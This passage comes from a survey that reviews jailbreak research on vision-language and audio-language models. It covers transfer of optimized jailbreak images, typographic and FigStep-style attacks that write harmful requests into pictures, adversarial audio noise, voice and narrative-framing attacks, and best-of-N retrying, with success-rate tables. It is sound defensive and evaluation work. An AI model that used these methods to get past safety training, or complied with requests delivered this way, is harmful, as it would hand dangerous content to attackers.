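Attacking more of these near copies together improved transfer. With eight, the score on the remaining model was close to the maximum, unless that model was the one whose connector had been trained separately.

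An attacker is unlikely to have eight near copies of a secret commercial model. When a company lightly retrains a public model, however, anyone can download the original and make variants of it. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test this situation directly, but their results suggest that transfer is a greater risk for such a company.

Niu and colleagues had reported a few months earlier that their jailbreak images transferred from three versions of MiniGPT-4 to four other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this. Niu's team counted any answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal as a success, so nonsense could count, and they didn't report how often the models refused without the attack. The success rate they reported for LLaVA, about 25%, was roughly what Schaeffer's team measured on similar models with ordinary images. When Schaeffer's team gave LLaVA one of Niu's example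 requests with no image, they got almost the same harmful answer. These findings remove most of the evidence that Niu's images transferred, though they don't prove that none did.

Rando and colleagues also independently failed to transfer image jailbreaks in 2024. They used Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start, so the failure isn't limited to models that attach a separate encoder to a language model.

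### Why jailbreak images don't transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. Their 512-by-512-pixel images can take about 10^1,900,000 forms, compared with roughly 10^104 for a 20-token GCG text. With so many possibilities, the optimizer can easily find an image that exploits the peculiarities of one model or a group of eight models.

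The amount of freedom may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because attacks on classifiers also leave plenty of freedom and their adversarial examples still transfer. With a budget of 8/255, each input value can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10^185,000 versions of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

The other explanation concerns the connector. Training it on its own first was enough to prevent transfer between models that had started out identical, which suggests that transfer depends critically on how image vectors enter the language model.

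Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed this second idea into a theory. They distinguish attacks on a model's input data from attacks on its internal representations, and argue that only the first kind transfers reliably. Suppose that a network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its representation of the input x, and w is a list of weights that turns the representation into an output. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two Qs cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to x therefore affects them equally, and an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

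Now suppose that the attacker adds a change δ to the representation instead. The first network's output shifts by w · δ, but the second's shifts by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

√(2/(πH))

where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. For 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

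Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks that perturbed the pixels transferred between the classifiers, but attacks that perturbed internal layers generally didn't. They also attacked language models by optimizing "soft prompts", which are sequences of vectors that don't correspond to words. These rarely transferred between independently developed models, but they did transfer between 13 variants of one Llama model, whose internal representations were very similar.

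Gupta and colleagues apply the theory to vision-language models by treating text as input data and an image as closer to a change in the language model's representations. Jailbreak texts optimized on two Prismatic models transferred to others in the family, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. They also compared the vectors that different models' connectors produced for the same images, and found no two models with similar vectors. When they bypassed the connector and optimized the vectors directly, the resulting jailbreaks transferred. This suggests that the connector is an obstacle to transfer, but a user who can only upload an image can't bypass it this way.

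The theory is less clear about why pixels count as data for a classifier but as representations for a vision-language model. Misdescription attacks also change only pixels, and they transfer to GPT-6 Astra. A plausible explanation is that transfer depends on what the altered image imitates. If several encoders represent an altered picture of a teapot as a violin, the models behind them will probably describe a violin, because they have all learned how to respond to pictures of violins. No ordinary picture makes every model answer a forbidden question, so an attacker who optimizes for compliance tends to find vectors that work only on the language model and connector under attack.

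### Later successes and their conditions

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest exception. Its method, UltraBreak, uses one surrogate model, Qwen2-VL, to produce a single image meant for many requests and models. The method restricts the kinds of pattern the optimizer can use and rewards answers that match the target's meaning, not only its exact words. Without the restrictions, the image worked better on the surrogate but worse on other models, which supports Schaeffer's suggestion that constraints might help.

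UltraBreak also rewords the harmful request to encourage the model to comply. The table shows success rates on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests, for four models that the researchers didn't use to make the image.

| Target model | No attack (%) | Reworded request, no image (%) | Reworded request and image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9 | 51.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.3 | 12.4 | 60.3 |
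| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3 | 92.1 | 88.3 |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.0 | 7.6 | 66.0 |

The image evidently transferred to Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, where the reworded request achieved little without it. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the wording accounted for more than half of the increase, and on LLaVA the image added nothing. These figures show how much the image adds to a reworded request, and its effect with a plain request may differ.

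The evidence from commercial models is weaker. Cui and colleagues tested three small commercial models on a selection of requests that excluded the most harmful ones. The attack success rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These figures compare the full attack with no attack, so some of the modest gains may come from the wording rather than the image.

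Cui and colleagues' tests of older methods are consistent with the earlier failures to transfer. One method, which optimizes an image and a piece of text together, succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests on the surrogate model but only 20.0% on five other models, where plain requests succeeded 40.6% of the time. The method of Qi and colleagues had no clear advantage over plain requests on the other models. That result is weak evidence about transfer, because in this test the image succeeded less than 1% of the time even on the surrogate.

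Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Attack*, achieved a higher success rate against commercial models (52.8%), and a rate of 58.5% overall. They tested models of the GPT-4o and Llama 4 generation, including some with separate filters for requests and answers. Their attack hides the harmful instruction inside another task, uses further text to get past the filters, and adds images optimized on one vision encoder. They report that these images transfer broadly to other models, which they attribute to similarities between encoders. The 58.5% is for the whole combination, so it can't be compared with Schaeffer's results for images alone.

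The jailbreak studies also used older commercial models than the latest work on misdescription did. A 60% success rate for misdescription on GPT-6 Astra is no evidence that a jailbreak image would work on that model.

### How the surveys treat transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues published their negative result in July 2024, too late to be covered in the surveys led by Shayegani, Xin Liu and Fan. Those surveys had to rely on earlier papers, whose claims of transfer mostly concerned something other than jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues list 18 earlier attack papers and mark four as having demonstrated transfer. Two of the four concern wrong or attacker-chosen descriptions, one is the Bard study, and the last is the paper by Niu and colleagues, whose result Schaeffer and colleagues dispute.

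When images got past Bard's filters in the study by Dong and colleagues, Bard only described them. The study didn't use an image to make Bard comply with a harmful request. Yet Schaeffer's own list labels it a jailbreak as well as a misclassification, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* also labels it a jailbreak. A reader who sees the study listed among jailbreaks could easily conclude that jailbreak images had transferred to a commercial chatbot in 2023.

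Jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same architecture and starting weights, so the claim in *Jailbreak Connectivity* that transfer often weakens between different architectures is too optimistic about them. The claim also understates how well an attack can transfer when it only makes a model misdescribe an image, since M-Attack did this on commercial models whose architectures are unknown.

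Jain and colleagues separate the two outcomes better because they sort attacks by goal. But their count of 36 black-box works combines the two outcomes and includes attacks that involve no optimization, such as FigStep, so it can't show how often optimized jailbreak images transfer.

Existing adversarial images easily overfit one model or prompt and then fail on others, according to *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Daizong Liu had earlier led the survey of July 2024.

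Jain's explanation that multimodal models inherit the weaknesses of their encoders fits misdescription well, since attacks on public encoders mislead commercial models. But if inherited weaknesses were also the main cause of jailbreaks through optimized images, those images should transfer between models with the same encoder, and they didn't in Schaeffer's experiments.

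## Why do written words and ordinary pictures work without any optimization?

A visitor can attack the museum's assistant with a photo of a handwritten card, without gradients, a surrogate model or knowledge of the encoder. The attack works on any model that can read the card, so it avoids the transfer problem that stops most optimized jailbreak images from working on other models. Researchers first used written words to make an image classifier give a wrong label, before vision-language chatbots existed.

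### Written labels that mislead CLIP

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of several possible captions and choosing the closest. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) showed that writing in the picture can outweigh the object. The technology news site The Decoder reported one of the paper's examples, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because a handwritten note with the word "iPod" was attached to it. In another example, CLIP classified a dog as a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture.

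The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, had been studying units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in any form. One unit responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photo of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. They called this a typographic attack, and OpenAI pointed out that it takes only pen and paper.

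Later studies traced the weakness to particular parts of the encoder. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests typographic attacks on household robots, cites evidence that a few specialized components in CLIP's later layers pass information about written words into the final representation. It also cites SCAM, a large collection of real-world typographic attacks that lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. Words added by software had much the same effect as handwriting. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), earlier work showed that CLIP's ability to read words can be separated from its ability to recognize objects. Developers can therefore try to suppress reading while keeping CLIP's other abilities.

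### Putting the whole request in the picture

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) jailbreaks models by turning a harmful request into an image of plain black text and pairing it with a typed instruction to complete what the image shows. The typed instruction is the same for every request and contains nothing forbidden.

The test used 500 harmful questions on ten topics, with the answers checked by hand. An attack counted as successful if any of five attempts produced a forbidden answer.

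| Model | Typed question (%) | FigStep (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 57.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 45.4 | 88.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat, 7B | 23.8 | 82.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 7B | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 13B | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| CogVLM | 8.2 | 87.0 |
| Average | 44.8 | 82.5 |

Including CogVLM exaggerates FigStep's average effect. CogVLM seldom refused the typed questions, but it handled text without an image badly and often replied that the image contained no such information. Among the other models, the average success rate rises from 52% with typed questions to 82% with FigStep. These results also depend on allowing five attempts per question. With a single attempt on a smaller set of questions, FigStep succeeded on 82% for the larger LLaVA model, but on only about 60% for CogVLM and for MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat.

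Gong and colleagues then varied the text and the image separately, using 50 questions.

| Typed text | Image | LLaVA-1.5, 13B (%) | MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat (%) | CogVLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | None | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Harmful request and FigStep's instruction | None | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Instruction to answer the question shown | Harmful question | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep's instruction | Harmful request | 92 | 90 | 82 |

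The second and fourth rows contain the same information, so the image clearly makes a difference. But moving a question into an image isn't enough, since the third row shows that this worked less well than typing the question for LLaVA and CogVLM. Gong and colleagues think that a direct request for an answer triggers refusal more easily than a request to complete something. If so, the models' safety training extends to written words in images to some degree. The success rates alone can't confirm this, since a model that misunderstands the task also fails to give a harmful answer.

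FigStep also did better than several attacks that require optimization. Gong and colleagues selected 150 questions that MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat had never answered when typed. On the questions about illegal activities, FigStep succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 30% for the perturbed images of Qi and colleagues and 0% for GCG, the text optimizer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qi's method, which optimizes an image on a general collection of harmful sentences rather than for each question.

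Gong and colleagues also altered images of random noise until the encoder represented them much like the images of text. The altered images succeeded on 80% of the same questions. The attack evidently depends on how the encoder represents the image, whether or not a person can see words in it.

### Letting the picture supply the subject

An attacker can also type most of the request and show only its subject in a picture. A visitor might ask the museum's assistant where to find "this object" and attach a picture of the treasure. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built on this principle, with 1,680 questions in 13 categories. Each question comes with three images: one made by an image generator to depict the key phrase, one showing the phrase as written words, and one combining the two.

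Ye and colleagues report results for LLaVA-1.5-7B and for DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B, released in 2025. Their LLaVA figures are identical to those in the original paper, but they leave out its baseline for typed questions without an image. The table includes that baseline and adds an average for each of two groups of categories, calculated from the published results.

| Model and input | Published average (%) | Eight harmful categories (%) | Five advice and politics categories (%) |
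|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, typed question only | 41.01 | 11.4 | 88.4 |
| LLaVA, generated picture | 45.37 | 16.1 | 92.2 |
| LLaVA, written words | 71.52 | 55.2 | 97.6 |
| LLaVA, both | 72.14 | 55.6 | 98.6 |
| Janus-Pro, generated picture | 46.07 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
| Janus-Pro, written words | 78.09 | 70.0 | 88.8 |
| Janus-Pro, both | 79.94 | 67.7 | 98.0 |

The eight harmful categories include illegal activity, hate speech, malware and fraud. The other five are financial advice, legal opinion, health consultation, political lobbying and government decisions. In those five, the scoring rules count many ordinary answers as unsafe. A model asked about money, law or health must warn of the risks and say that it isn't certified to advise, and a model asked about politics must not express an opinion. LLaVA fails on 92% of the financial questions without an image and on 97% to 100% with one. Janus-Pro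 fails on all of them with each of the three kinds of image.

These categories raise the average success rates but make the attack's effect look smaller, because their rates are already high without the attack. Written words raise LLaVA's overall average by about 30 points, but they raise its average for the eight harmful categories by 44 points, from 11% to 55%. FigStep's results show the same pattern. On MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat, FigStep raised success from 5% to 77% on the seven topics that don't involve expert advice, and from 67% to 96% on law, finance and health.

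The missing baseline matters most for generated pictures. Questions paired with these pictures jailbreak LLaVA 45.37% of the time, but the typed questions alone reach 41.01%, so the first figure by itself exaggerates the pictures' effect. Xuannan Liu and colleagues' summary of the benchmark as a method that uses generated images is similarly misleading, because the written words account for most of its effect.

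The published averages for the two models aren't quite comparable either. LLaVA's are simple averages of the 13 categories, while Janus-Pro's seem to give more weight to categories with more questions. Simple averages for Janus-Pro would be 44.4%, 77.2% and 79.4%, which would put it slightly below LLaVA for generated pictures instead of slightly above. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge instead of GPT-4. Janus-Pro is still probably more vulnerable to written words, since the difference in the eight harmful categories is about 15 points.

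Ye and colleagues suggest that Janus-Pro is safer in the second half of the category list, which they say requires more reasoning about text and images together. That half is mostly advice and politics, where the score depends on disclaimers and neutrality. It also includes privacy violations, where Janus-Pro does much worse than LLaVA (86% against 51% for the combined images).

Generated pictures probably have so little effect because they often fail to convey the request. A picture can show a weapon, but economic harm is hard to draw, and in that category attacks with generated pictures succeeded only 4% of the time on LLaVA. Xin Liu and colleagues also found that some of the twelve models they tested seemed safe only because they misread the words, described the image or answered a different question, so they recorded how often each model refused as well. None of the models combined a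 low attack success rate with a high refusal rate.

### Requests in unusual forms

Other attacks require the model to reconstruct the request. Ye and colleagues describe attacks that draw the request as a flowchart, give the model the role of a villain shown in the picture, or disguise the harmful words and have the model decode them. Another attack divides a request between the text and the image so that neither part seems harmful. Similar attacks on text-only models use ciphers or languages that are rare in the training data.

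These attacks all exploit a gap between what a model can understand and what its safety training covered. A model that can interpret a flowchart can follow a harmful one, and it may do so if its developers never trained it to refuse requests in that form. Improving a model's reading and reasoning would therefore make it more vulnerable unless its safety training also improved.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often some of these attacks succeed in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. Three kinds of disguise succeeded 64% to 68% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 25% to 31% of the time on InternVL-Chat-19B. An attack that shuffles the parts of the request succeeded 85% of the time on LLaVA and 69% of the time on InternVL.

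### Newer models

LLaVA-1.5 and Janus-Pro are small, open models, and both are old by late 2026. In the refusal tests by Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 lost nearly all of its refusals when an image conveyed part of the request, while the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash lost about a third of theirs. Newer models seem to have the same weakness in a milder form.

In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 recent models on a benchmark that separately labels how well the text and the image conceal the harm. They compared the models' written reasoning with their final answers and concluded that multimodal models urgently need safety training that takes this reasoning into account.

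Models can give unsafe answers even when nobody is attacking them. Each of the 167 questions in SIUO pairs harmless text with a harmless picture that together call for caution, such as a question about jumping and a photograph of someone at the edge of a cliff. In results that Ye and colleagues reproduce, two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave unsafe answers to 49% and 48% of the open-ended questions, compared with 78% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 84% for Janus-Pro. To refuse, a model has to work out what the text and picture mean together, which is harder than recognizing a forbidden phrase.

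### Misreading and failing to refuse

*Dyslexify* (2025), which presents a defense for CLIP, treats FigStep and the mislabeled apple as the same kind of attack. Ye and colleagues likewise group FigStep under "malicious typography" with an attack that uses words to make a model misclassify objects. Jain and colleagues include typographic attacks among those that exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions. That description fits FigStep well but not the apple, because the word "iPod" is not an instruction.

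Both attacks require an encoder that can read, and LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP as its encoder. CLIP mislabels the apple as an iPod because the writing competes with the object, whereas FigStep's image contains only writing, which the model reads correctly. Gong and colleagues draw a similar contrast with prompt injection, where the words in the image compete with the user's text instead of working together with it as they do in FigStep.

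The remedies differ too. A model that ignored all writing in images would resist both attacks, but it couldn't read a menu or a street sign. Giving the object more weight than the label would be enough to protect CLIP. It wouldn't stop FigStep, because the image contains no object and the model has to refuse the request it reads there. FigStep takes its method of delivery from the attack on CLIP, but it succeeds only when the model fails to refuse, a failure that isn't possible in CLIP because it doesn't answer requests.

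### Why the refusals fail

The simplest explanation is that safety training mostly used text. The encoder and connector learn to give written words in an image roughly the same meaning as typed words, but nobody trains the model to refuse harmful requests written that way. Gong and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the internal representations of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed, but the groups overlapped when the questions appeared in images.

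This evidence is weaker than it looks. FigStep's typed text is the same for harmful and harmless questions, so one would expect their representations to be more alike. The researchers also plotted the representations in two dimensions, which can hide differences.

A lack of harmful images in the training data evidently can't be the whole problem. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained only the language model inside a vision-language model, using only text, to unlearn harmful answers. This also protected the vision-language model against attacks through images, and worked better than unlearning with both text and images.

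A second explanation is that training a model to handle images weakens its refusals. According to Ye and colleagues, the damage is greater when developers retrain more of the model, and some of the training data contains harmful material. Removing this material restores only part of the lost safety. But weakened refusals can't account for FigStep's success on MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat, or for the success of Qi's perturbed images, because MiniGPT-4's developers left the language model unchanged.

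The remaining explanation is that an image shifts the model's internal representation of a request away from the region where the model refuses. Some researchers believe that this shift prevents the model from recognizing harm. In March 2026, Wei and colleagues argued instead that the model recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. They objected that earlier tests had used requests rewritten without the harmful words, so nobody could tell whether the image or the new wording had caused the jailbreak. In their own tests, they kept the harmful text unchanged and only added an image.

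Even a blank image raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28%. Xin Liu and colleagues had found no such effect with unrelated photographs. The same model gave unsafe answers to about 5% of questions on illegal activity, with or without one. The two teams used different questions and judges, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

In the three models that Wei and colleagues studied, harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed distinct groups, which a linear classifier could tell apart almost perfectly from the middle layers onward. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality, so the models had probably detected something wrong.

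To measure the shift, Wei and colleagues defined a direction that leads from refusals to jailbreaks:

d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

where μ_jail and μ_ref are the average representations of successful jailbreaks and refused requests. They then calculated how far the image moves a request along this direction:

s(x) = (h(x) − h(x′)) · d

Here h(x) is the representation of the text with the image, and h(x′) is the representation of the same text alone. Dividing s by the total size of the shift gives the cosine of the angle between the shift and d. The cosine was usually above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs.

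The researchers used jailbreaks to define the direction, so successful jailbreaks would tend to score higher in any case. It is more telling that the direction hardly changed when calculated from three sets of requests and three kinds of image. The shift and the success rate also both rose when a picture showed more of the harmful subject and less noise, or matched the text more closely.

The best evidence comes from changing the representations directly. When Wei and colleagues moved LLaVA's representations of refused requests along the direction, 68% to 80% of those requests became successful jailbreaks. When they removed the shift from requests with combined images, the success rate fell from 85% to 12% on HADES, another set of harmful requests with images, and from 81% to 12% on MM-SafetyBench. The direction therefore affects whether LLaVA refuses, though Wei and colleagues tested no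 model larger than 19 billion parameters.

Their main experiments keep the harmful words in the typed text, unlike FigStep and the original MM-SafetyBench. Generated pictures were then as effective as written words, with success rates of 81% and 80% on LLaVA, presumably because the picture no longer had to convey the request. When the picture does supply the harmful subject, the text alone is a harmless request that the model has no reason to refuse, so the image can't be said to move the model from refusal to compliance.

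Wei and colleagues also tested their correction on such requests. On HADES, it reduced the success rate from 68% to 4% for InternVL-Chat-19B, but only from 67% to 35% for LLaVA. More than half of the attacks that had worked on LLaVA still worked, so the shift they measured doesn't fully explain these jailbreaks. LLaVA may have failed to recognize the harm in the requests that still succeeded.

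## What do reviews of audio attacks find?

Audio attacks that use computed noise resemble the perturbed images described earlier, and those that use ordinary speech resemble the photographed card. Researchers used computed noise against speech recognizers, the programs that transcribe speech, before audio-language models existed.

### Making a speech recognizer hear a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, wanted to change any recording slightly so that DeepSpeech, an open speech recognizer, would transcribe it as any phrase they chose. In simplified form, their problem was

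minimize ‖δ‖₂² − c · log p(t | x + δ) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

where x is the recording, δ the added noise, t the chosen phrase and c a weight that balances the two aims. dBₓ(δ) is the loudness of the noise relative to the recording. Each time the search succeeded, they lowered the limit τ and continued.

The probability p is harder to calculate for DeepSpeech than for an image classifier. DeepSpeech estimates the current letter 50 times a second, and many sequences of letters and pauses spell the same phrase, so calculating p requires adding up the probabilities of all those sequences.

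Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings and tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe each phrase exactly. Every attack succeeded. The added noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe music as speech, or transcribe nothing when someone was speaking.

Like a jailbreak, this attack tries to make the model output a whole target sentence, and its loss is the negative log-probability of that sentence. But a speech recognizer doesn't refuse requests, so the attacker only has to make it transcribe the audio as that sentence.

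The attack differed from image attacks in two ways. The single-step fast gradient sign method could spoil a transcription but couldn't produce a chosen phrase, so Carlini and Wagner concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples doesn't hold for audio. The noise also stopped working when they played the audio through a speaker and recorded it again. They left open whether the same noise could work on many recordings, and whether it could fool other speech recognizers.

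Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made the noise practically inaudible. A loud sound masks quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, so they put the noise where the recording would mask it. The attack still produced every sentence they chose. They also made noise that still worked with simulated room echoes, but didn't achieve this in real rooms.

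### Transfer between speech recognizers

Noise optimized against one speech recognizer rarely worked on another. *SoK* (2020), a review of attacks on speech recognition and speaker identification, reports that transfer is unlikely even between networks with the same architecture, training data and random seed. Tiny random differences in how graphics processors ran the training were enough to prevent it. The review found one partial exception, in which the commercial target was probably a retrained version of the recognizer used to optimize the noise. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites a similar failure to transfer between copies of another recognizer that differed only in their random seed.

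These earlier results resemble what Schaeffer and colleagues found for jailbreak images in 2024 much more closely than the results on image classifiers do. In both cases, attackers optimized for a particular text, and the attacks transferred only to close relatives of the attacked model, if at all.

Newer recognizers are easier to attack this way. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) showed that targeted noise transfers to several recognizers trained with self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from recordings without transcripts, and identified this training as the main cause. One of the networks they tested, HuBERT, is also the encoder in the audio-language models SpeechGPT and Spirit LM. That makes transfer between such models more plausible, but a jailbreak also has to overcome the language model's refusals.

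### From transcription to jailbreaks

*I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) cites the work of Qin's team and of Carlini and Wagner as predecessors, but takes its method from the image attack by Qi and colleagues. Gupta's team optimized recordings to make SALMONN-7B produce, without a typed request, the same 66 hateful sentences that Qi's team had used. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack therefore influenced this jailbreak indirectly, though one of the techniques Gupta's team used to hide the noise came from research on speech recognition.

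The recordings were tested with 140 harmful prompts that SALMONN refused without an attack. The best recording succeeded on 65% of the prompts that expressed hatred of the groups named in the 66 sentences, and the attack also had considerable success on other topics. With inaudible noise, the best rate was 55%. However, these are the highest results from 178 experiments, and recordings with a limit on the noise averaged only 17.7%. Unoptimized random noise succeeded 8% of the time.

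Gupta and colleagues also answered, for jailbreaks, one of the questions from 2018. They optimized a one-second burst of noise to work when played before any of four recordings, then placed it before a fifth. The attack succeeded on 20% to 37% of prompts, depending on the fifth recording.

Researchers transcribed the altered recordings with Whisper, a speech recognizer that SALMONN also uses to process sound, to find out how the model interpreted them. Whisper transcribed a piece of music as hostile first-person statements that human listeners couldn't make out. But recordings with inaudible noise kept their normal transcripts and still succeeded as attacks 7% to 40% of the time, so screening only the transcripts would miss them. Re-recording the sound through the air with a phone reduced success more than any other distortion, although many of the attacks still worked.

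*AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports success rates of at least 73% on another model, Qwen-Audio, for noise that works across many requests. Making such noise required optimizing it on several requests at once. In the paper's test of an attacker with limited control, noise optimized on a single request almost never worked on others.

### Four layers with different origins

Only some of the four layers that Feng and colleagues distinguish in their May 2026 review descend from adversarial examples.

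| Layer | What the attacker changes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The words | Text jailbreaks |
| Acoustic | Accent, emotion, age, gender, style or language | Variation in natural speech |
| Signal, optimized | The waveform, by computed noise | Adversarial examples |
| Signal, ordinary edits | Speed, pitch, echo, compression or background sound | Audio processing |
| Embedding | Speech tokens or the encoder's output | Adversarial examples |

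Attacks at the semantic layer are the most similar to typed jailbreaks, and the recording itself can be ordinary. The attacker may read a known jailbreak aloud, put the request into a story or role-play, or bury it among harmless tasks. For example, an attacker might ask the museum's assistant to play a forgetful guide who blurts out the treasure hunt's solution.

The signal layer combines optimized noise with ordinary audio edits. Feng and colleagues say that early work on optimized noise adapted methods from speech recognition, and they cite studies that use PGD or build on earlier triggers for Whisper. Ordinary edits need no gradients and resemble older attacks that *SoK* calls signal-processing attacks. Those attacks exploit the way a recognizer converts sound into features and, unlike optimized noise, had been shown to transfer.

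One attack on the embedding layer searches for a harmful sequence of speech tokens, much as GCG searches for words, and then synthesizes sound from it. Another learns a single change to the encoder's output that steers many answers. Feng and colleagues' review cites Mądry's work on adversarial training but not Carlini and Wagner's 2018 work, so its readers can't trace these attacks back that far.

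### One experiment on ten models

Feng and colleagues also compared attacks in the experiment that produced the baseline rates given earlier for plain spoken requests and refusals of harmless requests. They tested ten open models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and used a single language model as the judge. On a sample of answers to harmful requests, the judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

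For the semantic attacks, another language model rewrote each request once. For the other two attacks, the researchers made 20 versions of each request, including the plain one, and counted a success if any version worked. They repeated the tests with VoiceShield, a separate program that screens the recording, and with a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests and answer others normally.

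| Attack or measure | Versions tried | No defense (%) | VoiceShield (%) | Defensive prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 1 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Spoken text jailbreak | 1 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing | 1 | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request among harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Voice variations | 20 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Signal changes | 20 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
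| Published average | – | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Benign refusal rate | – | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The published average over attacks includes the plain request, which isn't an attack. Without it, the three averages are 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%. The defensive prompt is still clearly the stronger defense, but with it the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests. VoiceShield stopped almost all the spoken text jailbreaks but did little against the voice variations.

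Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On three of the ten models, a single attempt using narrative framing succeeded more often than the best of 20 voice variations. On Audio Flamingo 3, all three semantic attacks did worse than the plain request, which succeeded 22% of the time. MOSS-Audio-4B looked fairly safe, with a published average attack success rate of 5.3%, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests.

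"Voice variations" is also a somewhat misleading name, because the researchers varied the language, using ten in all, as well as the accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, and 100 of those were the plain requests, so about 90% of the variations were translations. This means we can't attribute the 45.8% to tone of voice or accent.

None of the attacks in the experiment used gradients, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test optimized noise or the embedding layer. Their results show that open models are vulnerable to rewording, translation and ordinary edits, but not whether these models are vulnerable to attacks derived from adversarial examples.

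### Why repeated attempts raise the success rate

Trying many versions and keeping the best is called best-of-N jailbreaking, after *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 2%, one attempt nearly always fails, but 50 attempts succeed about 64% of the time:

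1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

An attack that succeeds 64% of the time within 50 attempts may be weaker per attempt than one that succeeds 10% of the time on the first try.

In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the plain request accounted for about 7 of the 45.8 points, and the 19 variations added the other 39. If each variation had the same independent chance of succeeding where the plain request failed, a chance of about 3% would be enough to produce this result. Narrative framing reached 37.6% with one attempt, so a fair comparison would give it 20 different stories or give the voice attack a single random variation.

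Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly, because some requests are much easier than others. Suppose that 10 of 100 requests succeed 20% of the time per attempt and the other 90 never succeed. The average for one attempt is again 2%, but 50 attempts per request would succeed on only about 10% of the requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that such differences shape how success grows with N, and disputes earlier reports of a clean power law. Nobody can reliably convert a published rate for 20 attempts into a rate for one or 600 without knowing how the requests differ.

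Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as unsafe, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among 20 safe answers is about 18%.

Best-of-N rates are still useful because a real attacker can often try again, but they measure how often at least one of many attempts succeeds, not how dangerous a particular accent or echo is. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found no significant relationship between the variations that succeeded and the content of the request, which suggests that the attack depends more on chance than on finding the right variation. However, preparing and testing 20 voice variations took Feng and colleagues about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for narrative framing.

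### A larger benchmark

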